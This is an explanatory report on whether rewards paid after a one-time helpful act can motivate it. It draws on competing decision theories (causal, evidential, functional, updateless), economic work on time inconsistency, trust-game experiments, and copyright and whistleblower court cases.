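# Retroactive rewards for one-time actions: whether they motivate, and what competing decision theories say

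## The question and the terms it needs

A retroactive reward is a payment for an act already done, where nobody had promised payment when the person chose to act. For example, a woman pulls a stranger out of a river, and a year later the stranger sends her a cheque. In this report, the actor is the person who chooses, once, whether to do a helpful act that requires some sacrifice. The rewarder is the party who benefits and later chooses whether to pay. The rewarder chooses after the act is over, so no payment can change it.

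The rewarder may still pay out of gratitude or a sense of fairness. In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, a further question is whether the incentive itself can give the rewarder a reason to pay. The actor may have helped only because they expected this rewarder to pay. Such an incentive is acausal because the actor's choice depends on what the rewarder will do, but the later payment does not cause that choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether a rewarder who already has the help should give this dependence any weight and, if so, how much such incentives can achieve.

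### A dispute about retirement

An exchange on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of newer decision theories, sets out the main positions. Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote a widely discussed paper on the length of task that AI systems can complete, started it in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, his page of brief posts there. He asked what responsible retirement planning means if artificial general intelligence arrives. He had already thought about investments, but he worried that property rights might not survive the change. He wondered whether to build social and political capital instead, or to make his good works easy for future people and AIs to see.

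Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation that runs LessWrong, answered that if things go well, many future people will want to reward those who helped. He plans to spend part of whatever he then owns on doing so. He was not much worried about leaving a record, since a far more intelligent humanity should be good at working out who did what. Later in the exchange, he estimated a roughly 70% chance that, if humanity comes through the transition well, future civilisations will spend a decent amount of resources on aligning incentives retroactively.

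Kwa was more pessimistic, partly because past societies have handed out statues more freely than money. He also wrote that most people hold no decision theory on which paying someone afterwards for a one-time act provides an incentive, and that for the incentive to work, both sides would have to believe in it the way they believe in property rights.

This claim is about what people believe, so it could be true even if most people are mistaken. Habryka disputed the belief and argued that it would not last. He said people reward good work after the fact all the time, at least with status. He regards theories that rule out such incentives as simply false, and compared expecting much smarter people to hold them to expecting much smarter people to reject evolution. He conceded that he does not know how to calculate when the incentives work or how important they are.

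A third participant pressed on that concession, suggesting that even if the theory that rules out these incentives is wrong, the correct theory, once worked out mathematically, might still imply that paying afterwards creates "practically zero incentives" for people who live before the transition. Habryka called this possible but pretty unlikely. The objection is good regardless of its probability, because an incentive can exist in principle and be far too small to influence anybody. Habryka is mostly confident that such incentives exist, and an argument for their existence does not show how large they are.

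### Promises, prizes and reputations

Many payments arrive after the work and raise no puzzle. A salaried employee is paid at the end of the month, but her employer promised the salary before she did the work. That promise, which a court would enforce, helped cause her to do it.

A promise that nothing enforces is harder to classify. In *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects his LessWrong comments, Wei Dai objected to a proposal that people today should commit their much later selves to giving away a small share of their resources, arguing that nothing anyone can do now would bind those later selves. David Matolcsi, defending the idea, granted that the commitment would not be binding but thought people would probably keep it anyway, just as a child who solemnly vows to spend a hundred-millionth of his adult wealth on action figures will usually do so. If Matolcsi is right,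 the vow has some effect, because the adult has a promise to honour. If Dai is right, the later party is about as free as if nobody had made a vow, and the problem is nearly the same as for a retroactive reward.

An announced prize is a promise to whoever qualifies, and competitors know the sum and the conditions when they decide what to do. One reply to Habryka distinguished this from a retroactive reward by imagining a world in which the US government had already announced that it would award galaxies to people who do a great deal of good. People in that world could see the incentive without an unusual decision theory. The same reply noted that some prizes celebrate an accomplishment, while others guide what a field works on next. A prize that steers the next generation of researchers has ordinary effects on the future, and a sponsor can want those effects without caring whether the prize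 gave past winners a reason to act.

Repeated dealings are the easiest of these to confuse with one-time actions. Habryka offered the workplace as evidence: managers say they want to reward good work even after the fact, and colleagues would think badly of one who refused because it was a one-time thing. One participant replied that workers can expect an employer to keep its promises because breaking them would damage its reputation, so the dealing is not truly one-time. Another knew of no workplace that retroactively rewards good work by someone who has left. Habryka accepted that the example was not strictly one-time. Whenever a refusal would lose the rewarder future cooperation, the rewarder has a causal reason to give the reward. The hard case, where the theories disagree, requires a last meeting with no audience, which is rare in real life.

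### Four theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists usually introduce their disagreements through Newcomb's problem, devised by the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone. The contents are now fixed. Philosophers have never agreed on what she should do. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured taking both boxes and 21% favoured taking one. Most of the rest were undecided or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

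Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. The chooser cannot now affect whether the opaque box is full. If p is her probability that it is full, taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of p. A causal reasoner therefore takes both boxes and, against a good predictor, nearly always leaves with $1,000. Defenders of CDT answer that she could not have won the million, because it was never in her box. They can add that a causal reasoner, if given the chance before the forecast, would bind herself to take one box, because a commitment made that early does affect the forecast.

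Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. The chooser asks how much money she should expect if she learns that she took one box, and how much if she learns that she took both. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. At these stakes, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough to favor taking one box. Critics object that the choice is only evidence of what the box contains, and that a rational person should not give up $1,000 just to get evidence that the box holds $1,000,000.

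According to functional decision theory (FDT), one should choose as if setting the output of one's decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. The predictor in Newcomb's problem presumably works by modelling how the chooser reasons, so her procedure in effect runs twice, once in the model and once at the boxes. If it outputs "one box" at the boxes, it also did so in the model, and the million is there. In a cleaner case, two identical copies of a deterministic program run in distant rooms with identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000 for itself. A causal reasoner keeps the $1,000 because neither copy affects the other. A follower of FDT sends the million because both copies will give the same output.

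FDT and EDT agree in both of those cases, but for different reasons. They can differ when a predictor relies only on a gene that is common among people who take one box, without modeling anyone's reasoning. A follower of EDT still takes one box if her choice is evidence about her genes, while a follower of FDT takes both because nobody has run or predicted her decision procedure.

Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows the policy that looks best before its observations are taken into account, where a policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it forecasts that the chooser, seeing it full, would take it alone. The chooser sees the million. Causal and evidential reasoners would both take both boxes, because the money is in plain sight and taking the extra $1,000 is no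 longer evidence against it. A follower of UDT compares policies as they looked before she saw anything. Taking only the large box if it is full brings $1,000,000 when the predictor is reliable, while taking both brings an empty large box and $1,000. She therefore takes only the large box. FDT, as its proponents usually apply it, gives the same answer.

Many people find it absurd to give up $1,000 they can see for the sake of a prediction that has already come out well, and some proponents of these theories have doubts too. Dai, who first proposed UDT, finds it very puzzling that someone who cares only about the one real world should want her earlier self to overrule her better-informed later self. He no longer fully endorses UDT, though he still rates it above any other specific approach he knows. FDT, UDT and their relatives are together called logical decision theory (LDT). As the third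 participant in the retirement thread stressed, nobody has fully formalised them. What they imply outside simple cases is partly a matter of judgement, and people who like these theories disagree about it.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana can do one act that costs her 40 and is worth 1,000 to Ben. Ben can later pay her 100. They will never meet again, nobody else will hear of it, and Ben has promised nothing. For simplicity, assume each cares only about their own total.

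| What happens | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana does not help | 0 | 0 |
| Ana helps and Ben pays | +60 | +900 |
| Ana helps and Ben does not pay | −40 | +1,000 |

Both of them do better if Ana helps and Ben pays than if she stays at home.

If Ana thinks Ben will pay with probability p, helping is worth 100p − 40 to her, so she helps when p is above 0.4. All four theories agree on this. Her help would be one of the causes of any later payment, so even a strict causal reasoner in her position can act in the hope of a reward. Kwa is right that Ana has to believe in the payment, but a forecast about Ben is enough. She does not need to hold any particular decision theory herself, though she may have to guess which one he holds.

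Ben already has his 1,000. He finishes with 900 if he pays and 1,000 if he refuses, so refusing leaves him with more money, however grateful he is for the help. But if Ana can tell which policy Ben holds, his policy also determines whether he gets the help. If his policy is to pay when helped, he gets the help and ends with 900, whereas if it is never to pay, he gets no help and ends with nothing. The puzzle is that both calculations are correct, yet the first favors refusing and the second favors a policy of paying.

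Ben is in much the same position as the chooser who sees the million through the glass. Ana has already made her prediction, her help corresponds to the full box, and the 100 he could keep corresponds to the extra $1,000. Philosophers more often discuss this kind of choice using Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a man already driven to safety decides whether to pay his rescuer. The analogy with Newcomb's problem is imperfect because its predictor is assumed to be very reliable, while Ana is a person making a guess.

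The accuracy of Ana's guess about Ben can matter as much as which theory he holds. Suppose she would put his chance of paying at 50% whatever his policy was. She would help either way, and Ben would end up 100 poorer if he paid than if he refused. If she would instead put the chance at 20% whatever his policy was, she would stay at home, and his willingness to pay would gain him nothing. His policy can get him her help only if her estimate varies with it. The degree to which it varies is called tracking, and in Ana's case it depends on what she can find out about Ben before she acts.

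## Why a causal reasoner would not pay, and the ordinary reasons people do

Under CDT, Ana helps if she thinks the chance of payment is above 40%. In general, an actor who faces a cost c and a possible reward R should help if p, the probability of payment, is above c/R. A large reward can therefore justify helping even when payment is unlikely. If Ana expected Ben to pay 400 if he paid at all, a chance above 10% would be enough. Ben could pay almost 1,000 and still benefit, and at that level a chance just above 4% would be enough.

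The incentive works entirely through her belief, so she will help even if she is wrong to think that Ben will pay.

### Working backwards from Ben's choice

Ana could estimate p by using backward induction to work out what Ben will do. This means solving the last choice first, then using that answer to solve the choice before it. Ben chooses last. Under CDT he holds Ana's help fixed, so he refuses to pay and keeps the extra 100. If Ana knows his payoffs and knows that he reasons this way, she sets p to 0. She then expects to lose 40 by helping, so she stays at home and both end with nothing.

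Ana doesn't have to be certain about Ben for this to happen. Suppose she thinks there is a probability q that he is a causal reasoner who cares only about money, and that otherwise he would definitely pay. Then p is 1 − q, and she stays at home if q is above 0.6.

Ben ends up 900 worse off because Ana foresees that he would not pay. A defender of CDT can correctly point out that he has not chosen badly, since without Ana's help he never gets to choose. The induction also assumes that Ben cares only about his own total and that refusing does him no harm later. The ordinary reasons for paying mostly work by making one of these assumptions false.

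### Patents and time inconsistency

Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The plan that was best in advance is no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that, as a result, a well-meaning government that always does what is best from that point on can get worse results than one that follows a fixed rule.

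One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is the patent, which gives an inventor the sole right to sell an invention for some years. The prospect of income from it is part of why she does the work. But once the invention exists, the patent only raises its price and restricts its supply. A government that takes the invention as given would therefore do best to allow no patent on it. They thought that few people would seriously recommend this. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, and weigh the incentive to invent against the loss to consumers. The same reasoning would count against lengthening copyright on books that already exist.

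*Rules versus Discretion* (Barro 1984) takes the example further. A government free to act as it liked would void every old patent "once and for all" and keep issuing new ones. Because new inventions soon become old ones, potential inventors would expect their own patents to be voided too, and would invent less. The government would like everyone to treat the voiding as a one-time event, but inventors have no reason to do so.

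The law promises a patent before the work begins, so a patent isn't a retroactive reward. But the promise alone gives a later government no reason to keep it if that government considers only what its decision can still change. A rewarder who promised nothing faces the same choice, with even less obliging him to pay.

Kydland and Prescott proved the general point with two periods. Let x be what people do in the first period, π the policy the government chooses in the second, and S the welfare that everyone agrees it should maximise. A government that waits until the second period takes x as given and adjusts π until a small change no longer improves S. A government that could fix π at the start would add one more term to the calculation:

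(effect of π on x) × (effect of x on S)

Here the effect of x on S includes any effect through later behaviour. Assuming smooth functions and a solution that is not at the limit of the allowed range, waiting gives the best result only if this term is zero. That requires either that people's early choices do not respond to the later policy or that changing those choices would not affect welfare.

For Ben, the first factor is how much Ana's help depends on whether he will pay, and the second is the 1,000 that her help is worth to him. The first factor is closely related to tracking, because Ana's choice can respond to Ben's real policy only if her estimate does. Even a small dependence can matter. Kydland and Prescott stressed that people need only be able to predict policy partially to undermine the method of choosing whatever is best at each moment.

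According to Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, such situations arise when expectations about later policy shape what people do now, and what they do now also benefits or harms others. Both conditions hold for Ana and Ben, because her decision depends on what she expects from him and the 1,000 goes to him. If she kept the 1,000 herself, she would help without any payment.

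The later party can also be too generous. In another of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain, but once the houses are there, its best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build, and the government pays for the protection. A fixed rule against protecting such houses would have stopped people from building there. Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to consider how a policy affects the choices people make in advance, and that can favor refusing a reward as well as giving one.

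Barro's analysis of inflation has the same structure as Ben's predicament. A central bank can briefly boost the economy by creating more inflation than people expect. People know this, so they expect high inflation, and the bank has to deliver it to avoid an unexpectedly low rate. The best outcome, a successful surprise, is out of reach, and trying for it replaces the second-best outcome, low inflation, with the third-best, high inflation without a surprise. For Ben, the three outcomes are worth 1,000, 900 and 0.

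None of these economists concluded that the later policymaker reasons badly. Kydland and Prescott wrote that it is hard to fault a policymaker who does the best thing at each point. They thought the problem was that no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how their decisions affect earlier choices. They proposed binding the policymaker to a rule, a remedy that a causal reasoner can accept. Proponents of the newer decision theories say Ben should pay even without such a mechanism.

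### What makes a causal reasoner pay

A contract is the most direct mechanism. If Ben signs one before Ana acts, and a court would make him pay the 100 plus 50 in costs if he refused, then refusing leaves him with 850 and paying leaves him with 900. Ana can therefore rely on him to pay even if she thinks he is entirely selfish. Stone and Stremitzer, who study contract law, set out the corresponding prediction that, without a court to enforce a promise, people will invest too little in relying on it when they think the other side is likely to have a selfish reason to break it. Legal enforcement should reduce the problem. With a contract, Ben has an ordinary reason to pay even if he and Ana never meet again, but the payment is not a retroactive reward because he promised it before she acted.

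Contracts with a government are less secure, because the government can change the law. Barro noted that the difficulty of changing laws, along with constitutional limits on retroactive ones, helps protect patents. In the United States, the Gold Standard Act did not protect people who held gold or had contracts payable in gold when the government changed its policy in 1933.

Reputation can give Ben a reason to pay without a court, but it requires further meetings. Suppose that after each meeting he has a probability r of meeting another person in Ana's position, and that everyone stops helping him for good if he ever refuses to pay. Refusing saves him 100 today but loses him the 900 he would have gained from each later meeting, an expected loss of 900r/(1 − r). Paying is better for him if r is above 0.1. The threshold is this low because help is worth much more to him than it costs.

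The calculation no longer holds if everyone knows which meeting is the last. Ben will refuse to pay at that one, so nobody will help him there. His reputation is then worth nothing at the meeting before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. Reputation also depends on how people interpret what Ben does. If nobody treats his refusal as a sign of what he will do next, he loses nothing by refusing. Barro pointed out that a policymaker may have reason to live up to any of several sets of expectations, and theory does not show which of them people will settle on.

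People also have to see enough of what happened to judge Ben. Stokey discussed a central bank whose policy the public can infer only from the inflation rate, which also moves for other reasons, so the public sometimes punishes a bank that has done nothing wrong. If the bank instead manages an exchange rate that everyone can observe, the threat of punishment deters the bank from wrongdoing, and the public never has to carry it out. Ben has a similar problem if outsiders know he did not pay Ana but cannot tell whether she helped him. In such a case Ana may act only once, but Ben's decision is one of a series, so the case is no longer one-time in the sense that divides the theories.

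Ben might also pay to set a precedent for later actors, even if he will never need help again himself. A hospital that rewards a nurse for exposing a fraud may encourage nurses elsewhere to do the same, and a government that honours old patents reassures people working on new inventions. These rewards work by influencing what other people do later, so the cases are not one-time. Precedent is worth little if no later choice will resemble the one being rewarded. If a civilisation pays people for bringing it safely through a transition that can happen only once, nobody else will face that choice. It could still hope to show that it treats helpers well in general, but that is a weaker and more ordinary reason to pay.

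The actor can sometimes design the rewarder to pay. A founder can write into a charity's charter that it must support its early volunteers, and someone who builds a machine can program it to reward its builders. This can work in a one-time case with no audience and no future dealings, but the actor, or someone on her side, needs some control over what the rewarder becomes, which Ana doesn't have over Ben. A rewarder that wants to keep its money will get rid of an instruction to pay if it can, but one that wants to repay its helpers has no motive to remove that wish, because doing so would defeat what it now wants.

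Many people already have such a wish. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) modeled tastes as arising because they help people commit to actions that will later look unattractive. A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. According to Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, Frank's later book treats emotions as commitment devices. Guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

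If Ben would give more than 100 to avoid the guilt of refusing, he pays. He is still reasoning causally, because the guilt is an effect of refusing. This holds even if nobody is watching and he will never meet the other person again, so a taste for reciprocity can lead someone to pay in a fully one-time case. That fits the finding that many people return money to strangers in laboratory trust games. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace*, an essay on Frank's theory, distinguishes immediate self-interest from ultimate reward. Ben pays because he would feel bad otherwise. The advantage of attracting help may explain why people like him exist, but he need not think about it when he pays.

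The taste is profitable only if others can recognise it. Suppose some people in Ben's position are grateful and always pay, while the rest never do. If Ana cannot tell them apart, she helps everyone when more than 40% are grateful, and the ungrateful finish 100 richer than the grateful. When fewer than 40% are grateful, she helps nobody, and gratitude earns nothing. If a blush lets her tell them apart, she helps only the grateful, who finish with 900 while the ungrateful get nothing. Ungrateful people would then gain by imitating the blush, so Frank's explanation depends on the sign being hard to fake.

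### Binding oneself in advance

A causal reasoner who knows all this can bind himself in advance instead of relying on a court or his conscience. Suppose Ana will find out what she can about Ben on Monday, decide that day whether to help, and act on Wednesday. On Sunday, Ben can give 100 to a trustee with irrevocable instructions to pay Ana if she helps. If she can verify this on Monday, she helps and he ends with 900. Otherwise she stays at home and he ends with nothing. Binding himself causes her to help, so under CDT he should do it, and he would pay up to 900 for the opportunity.

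Ben wants exactly what he wanted on Sunday, but on Tuesday the same arrangement is worth nothing to him because Ana has already made the decision he hoped to influence. If she decided to help, the arrangement costs him 100, and if she decided not to, it cannot change that.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) showed the same reversal in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, using a program that can rewrite itself. Another machine will copy the program, and the two copies will then play a game in which each cooperates or defects. Each scores 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. Before the copying, a program that follows CDT rewrites itself to cooperate, because this causes the copy to cooperate too and raises its score from 1 to 2. After the copying, it would not make the same change, because neither copy can now affect the other and defecting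 scores 1 more whatever the other does.

They concluded that a causal reasoner able to modify itself would adopt a rule that does well in problems of this type only if they begin after the modification. Unlike a logical decision theory, this rule would still do badly in problems that began earlier. They regard this as a serious defect, partly because someone with an old copy of the program could exploit it through blackmail. A defender of CDT can reply that the rule should treat the two kinds of problem differently, because commitments are useful for their effects and a commitment made today has no effect on a prediction made yesterday.

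If the line is there, it excludes a large class of retroactive rewards. A rewarder who does not exist until long after the act could not have bound itself before the actor decided, or influenced the actor's predictions about it. People alive at the time could set up a fund or an institution to pay on its behalf, which would be an ordinary cause of the actor's decision. If nobody did, a later civilisation that follows CDT has no earlier binding to honour, and under CDT it has no reason to act as though it had one.

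### Where payment influenced no prediction

Some people argue that this distinction will not last, because agents who keep binding themselves will eventually behave as LDT prescribes. DiGiovanni (2023) disagrees in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He argues that a causal reasoner can make a commitment that is useful because it causally shapes what others expect, but that it does not follow that the reasoner should pay when its commitment influenced nobody.

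A commenter called interstice challenged him with a case known as counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands one way, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands the other way, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid if asked. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so a causal reasoner would commit to it. Interstice added that an agent who does not know which such cases are coming has reason to commit to paying in all of them. An agent that makes neither commitment will collect less than one that follows LDT.

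DiGiovanni answered that he had in mind an agent that is asked for $100 without having had a chance to commit. He argued that competition favours agents whose expected behaviour leads others to treat them well, but not agents who do what would have helped only if they had been able to shape those expectations. He granted that LDT may be the simplest way to generalise from the useful commitments, but he expects agents who follow it to lose out when doing so requires a sacrifice and influences nobody.

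Interstice's broad commitment narrows the disagreement. An agent that makes such a commitment early will later pay in many situations it never foresaw, and an observer will find it hard to distinguish from a follower of LDT. But it pays in those situations because it bound itself beforehand, and the commitment brings it no benefit from predictions made earlier. The agent also loses money if its commitment covers cases that no prediction depended on, unless telling the cases apart would cost more than the unnecessary payments.

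For Ben, the argument is strongest if Ana knew nothing about him and would have helped whatever he was like. The success of people who bind themselves in advance then gives him no reason to imitate them. The argument is weaker if Ana studied him closely and saw what he was like, even though he never considered making a commitment. By DiGiovanni's own standard, being a person who pays would then have been an advantage, because she helped him based on what she saw. Even so, CDT gives him no reason to pay once she has helped.

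## What experiments and institutions show about paying for past acts

Economists have put tens of thousands of people in positions much like Ana's and Ben's, though for small sums. In the trust game, a sender has some money and may pass any part of it to a stranger, the receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver chooses how much to return. They play once, and neither has promised anything. The sender corresponds to the actor and the receiver to the rewarder, except that each chooses an amount instead of yes or no.

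A sender who passes x and gets back a fraction k of the tripled sum gains 3kx − x, so she profits only if k is above one third. The receiver, like Ben, ends with the most money by returning nothing, and a sender who expects this passes nothing.

### What people send and return

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the game to exclude the ordinary reasons for paying. The players could not build a reputation, sign a contract or punish each other. They were anonymous to one another, and even the experimenters could not match a decision to a person.

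EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a university summary of the experiment, gives the results for 32 pairs of students, who each started with $10. Thirty of the 32 senders passed some money, five passed all of it, and the average was $5.16. Receivers varied much more. Of the 28 who had been sent more than $1, 12 returned nothing or $1, while another 12 (11 according to *Reciprocal Motives*, a later paper on the same question) returned more than the sender had passed. Senders who passed $5 got back $7.17 on average, and those who passed all $10 got back $10.20. On average, senders lost about 50 cents.

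Most senders acted as Ana would if she were fairly hopeful about Ben, and a large minority of receivers justified that hope. But on average, senders got back slightly less than they sent.

*The Impact of Financial Histories on Individuals and Societies* (Jiang, Lunawat and Shapiro, 2015) reports that when Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing gave senders a questionnaire meant to prompt strategic reasoning, the amounts sent did not fall. This counts against the explanation that senders had simply failed to work backwards from the receiver's choice.

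Berg and colleagues also ran a second version in which 28 new pairs read a summary of what the first 32 pairs had done. On average, senders now made a profit of $1.10, and those who passed all $10 got back $13.17. The amount returned was also more closely correlated with the amount sent. Yet senders passed only 20 cents more on average than in the first version, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and there was only weak evidence that receivers were more generous.

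This version is relevant to tracking because the summary gave each sender information about receivers in general. It gave her no information about her own receiver, so that receiver's policy still could not affect her estimate. The receivers had also read the summary and may have copied what others did. Jiang and colleagues later ran five groups in succession, with each group after the first given a report on the previous one. Choices generally became more uniform, but the pattern was weaker and more mixed than in the original data. It would be unwise to conclude much from the history effect.

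The basic result is better supported. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders passed 50% of their money and receivers returned 37% of what they had available, according to a summary by Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024) in *The determinants of trust*. If the available money is just the tripled transfer, the sender gets back $1.11 for each dollar she passed, which is barely above break-even, and many individual experiments fall below that point. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, noted that if people saw the game only as an investment, they would "keep making bad investments".

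Senders passed less when they played with a simulated partner, or when the experimenters would pay out only some of the games, chosen at random. Receivers returned less when the experimenter multiplied the money by a smaller number. Hiding decisions from the experimenter had no significant effect, according to *Trust games*. This makes it harder to argue that receivers pay only because someone in the room might think badly of them.

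### Whether senders act on what they expect

Kovacs and colleagues examined how strongly senders' expectations of a return predicted how much they sent. They studied 7,236 adults in Germany, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the UK and the US, in samples representative of each country by age, gender and income. Participants played both roles, starting each with 10 units of currency ($10 in the American version). They knew that only one of their tasks would count for real money.

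Senders passed 60% on average, with 5% passing nothing and 28% passing everything. When the experimenters asked them afterwards how much they would expect back if they sent 5 units, the average answer was 9. This was a good estimate, since receivers who imagined getting 5 units chose to return an average of 37% of the 25 they would then have held, or about 9.

People who expected a larger return sent more. An increase of one standard deviation in the expected return, which is a typical difference between people, went with an extra 0.78 units sent. But expectations accounted for only 6.6% of the variation between senders. The amount the same person gave away in a dictator game, where one player divides money with a stranger who has no say, was a better predictor and accounted for 12.5% when considered separately. With every factor in the same model, expectations accounted for 4.5% and dictator-game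 giving for 10.4%, while 82% of the variation remained unexplained.

About 44% of the sending decisions fitted strict self-interest. In another 27%, people sent money although they apparently expected only to break even. The remaining 29% were inconsistent with trying to make as much money as possible. Ana's rule of helping only when p is above c/R therefore poorly describes many real people, who will help a stranger at some expected loss.

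The question about expectations could have skewed the result in either direction. People weren't paid for accurate answers, so careless answers may have hidden part of the relationship. But they answered after playing, and someone who has just sent a stranger most of her money may like to think she will get it back, which would make expectations look more important than they were.

A correlation also doesn't show that expecting a return makes people send. Trusting people might expect more and give more without the first causing the second. Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game*, tested for causation by varying the amount sent back and telling senders about the variation. This changed senders' expectations for a reason unrelated to their character, so a resulting change in what they sent would be an effect of the belief. The effect was significant,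 which is good evidence that people do more for a stranger when they have reason to expect more back.

### What receivers are paying for

It's less clear that receivers are rewarding anything. A receiver may return money because the sender chose to trust him, or because he now has more than she does and thinks that unfair. James Cox separated these motives in 2004 by comparing the trust game with two variants. People sent less than in the ordinary game when the receiver could not return anything, which suggests that they normally send some of the money in hope of a return. Receivers returned less when they got their money automatically rather than by a sender's choice, which suggests that part of the normal return is a response to that choice.

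The result about senders has replicated better than the result about receivers. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated all three games online with participants in the US. Senders again sent less when receivers could return nothing. But receivers who got the money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partner had chosen to send it. *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) had found the same two results with workers on an online job site. The sender's choice may still matter to receivers, since a small effect can fail to reach significance and online participants may differ from students in a laboratory. But the evidence that receivers pay because of what the sender did is now fairly weak.

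The evidence on individual receivers is also mixed. Kovacs and colleagues found that receivers returned more if they tended to match other people's contributions in a separate group game, a rough measure of reciprocity. This tendency mattered most when they had received small amounts. But giving in the dictator game again explained about 10% of the variation, more than any other factor. Much of what looks like repayment may therefore come from people who would have shared the money anyway.

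Suppose Ben pays Ana 100 because he is 1,000 richer and dislikes the inequality, and he would pay her the same if he had won the 1,000 in a lottery. Ana has an incentive to help if Ben can become rich only through her help, but not if he will be rich whatever she does, even though he is equally generous in both cases. Her incentive depends on the difference between what she gets if she helps and what she gets if she doesn't. This is easy to overlook in the trust game because the receiver's gain always comes from the sender.

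Habryka argued that most people feel strongly that they should not betray a partner, even in the last round of a game. If they didn't, he said, cooperation would unravel in every game with a known end, which clearly does not happen. Kwa replied that people have a norm against last-round betrayal because being trustworthy is useful. He did not think the norm extends to whatever our rough attempts at logical decision theory (LDT) might recommend.

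The trust game supports Habryka's claim about behaviour, since many receivers pay with no audience and no future dealings, but it doesn't favour his explanation over Kwa's. Even when experimenters remove reputation from the game, receivers may still follow habits they formed where reputation mattered. Guilt, generosity and a dislike of inequality could also produce all of the payments. Because the sender knows nothing about her particular receiver, his policy has almost no influence on what she sends, unless his choice is linked to the choices of people like him. A purely selfish receiver who followed LDT might therefore well keep everything. This makes it hard to treat the payments as evidence that receivers are reasoning about acausal incentives.

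### Longer copyright for old books

Institutions pay much larger sums than experimenters, but they may also have more motives for paying. The clearest public argument about whether a reward can motivate an act already done was in a US Supreme Court copyright case.

In 1998, Congress lengthened copyright by 20 years, to the author's life plus 70 years for most new works. The extension also applied to existing works still in copyright. Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books online, challenged the extension for existing works. The Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2 in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003).

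Seventeen economists, including Kenneth Arrow, Ronald Coase and Milton Friedman, filed a brief supporting him. They made the same argument about existing works that applies to old patents, and added that a longer copyright term makes it harder for other people to build on a book.

They also estimated how much the extra years would encourage new work. Suppose an author lives for 30 years after writing a book that earns the same amount every year. The old law would give royalties for 80 years and the new one for 100. At an interest rate of 7%, the additional 20 years raise the value of the royalties at the time of writing by only about 0.33%, because the money arrives so late. For a book earning $1 a year, this adds 5 cents to $14.22. Most books stop earning long before the 80 years are up, so the real increase is usually smaller.

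Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, relied partly on the fact that Congress had also applied its earlier general extensions, in 1831, 1909 and 1976, to existing works. She concluded that an author at any time in the previous 170 years could reasonably have understood the law as offering the current term plus any extension that Congress passed while her copyright lasted. The Court also thought Congress could reasonably want to match the longer term in the European Union, and it left the wisdom of the policy to Congress.

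The economists evaluated one extension after the books existed, while Ginsburg considered how a practice of extensions would look to an author before writing. Ben's two calculations differ in the same way. Ginsburg's reasoning is sound on this point. If authors expect Congress to lengthen old copyrights, they have slightly more reason to write, even though each extension comes after the books it covers were written.

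But by the brief's own arithmetic, the effect is small. An author who was certain of getting another 20 years would value her royalties 0.33% more, and one who saw a 50% chance of it would value them about 0.17% more. Justice Stephen Breyer similarly calculated in his dissent that a 1% chance of earning $100 a year for 20 years, starting 75 years in the future, was worth less than seven cents today. The incentive the Court described exists, but it is probably too small to have ever caused anyone to write a book.

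Even that small incentive has an ordinary explanation, and nothing about the extension requires an acausal motive. Congress deals with authors repeatedly, so treating old works well sets a precedent for people who have not yet written theirs. Congress also had political reasons to act, since film studios, music publishers and authors' heirs lobbied for the extension. Many of those who gained from it had not created the works.

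### Tips that came before the law

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers only for information that it first received after 21 July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act made the rewards law. The Act offers people who report securities fraud between 10% and 30% of the money that the government collects, provided that the penalties exceed $1 million.

Larry Stryker gave the SEC information about a company before the Dodd-Frank Act existed. The SEC later brought a successful case against the company, and Stryker applied for a whistleblower award. The SEC refused, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Stryker v. SEC* (2015).

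The court based its decision on the wording of the Act, not on whether a late reward could have motivated Stryker. Congress had included a provision to protect people who came forward after the Act passed but before the SEC had written its rules. That provision would make little sense if Congress had meant to cover everyone who had ever sent in a tip. The judges thought the text was unclear overall. Under the law at the time, they deferred to the SEC's reading because it was reasonable.

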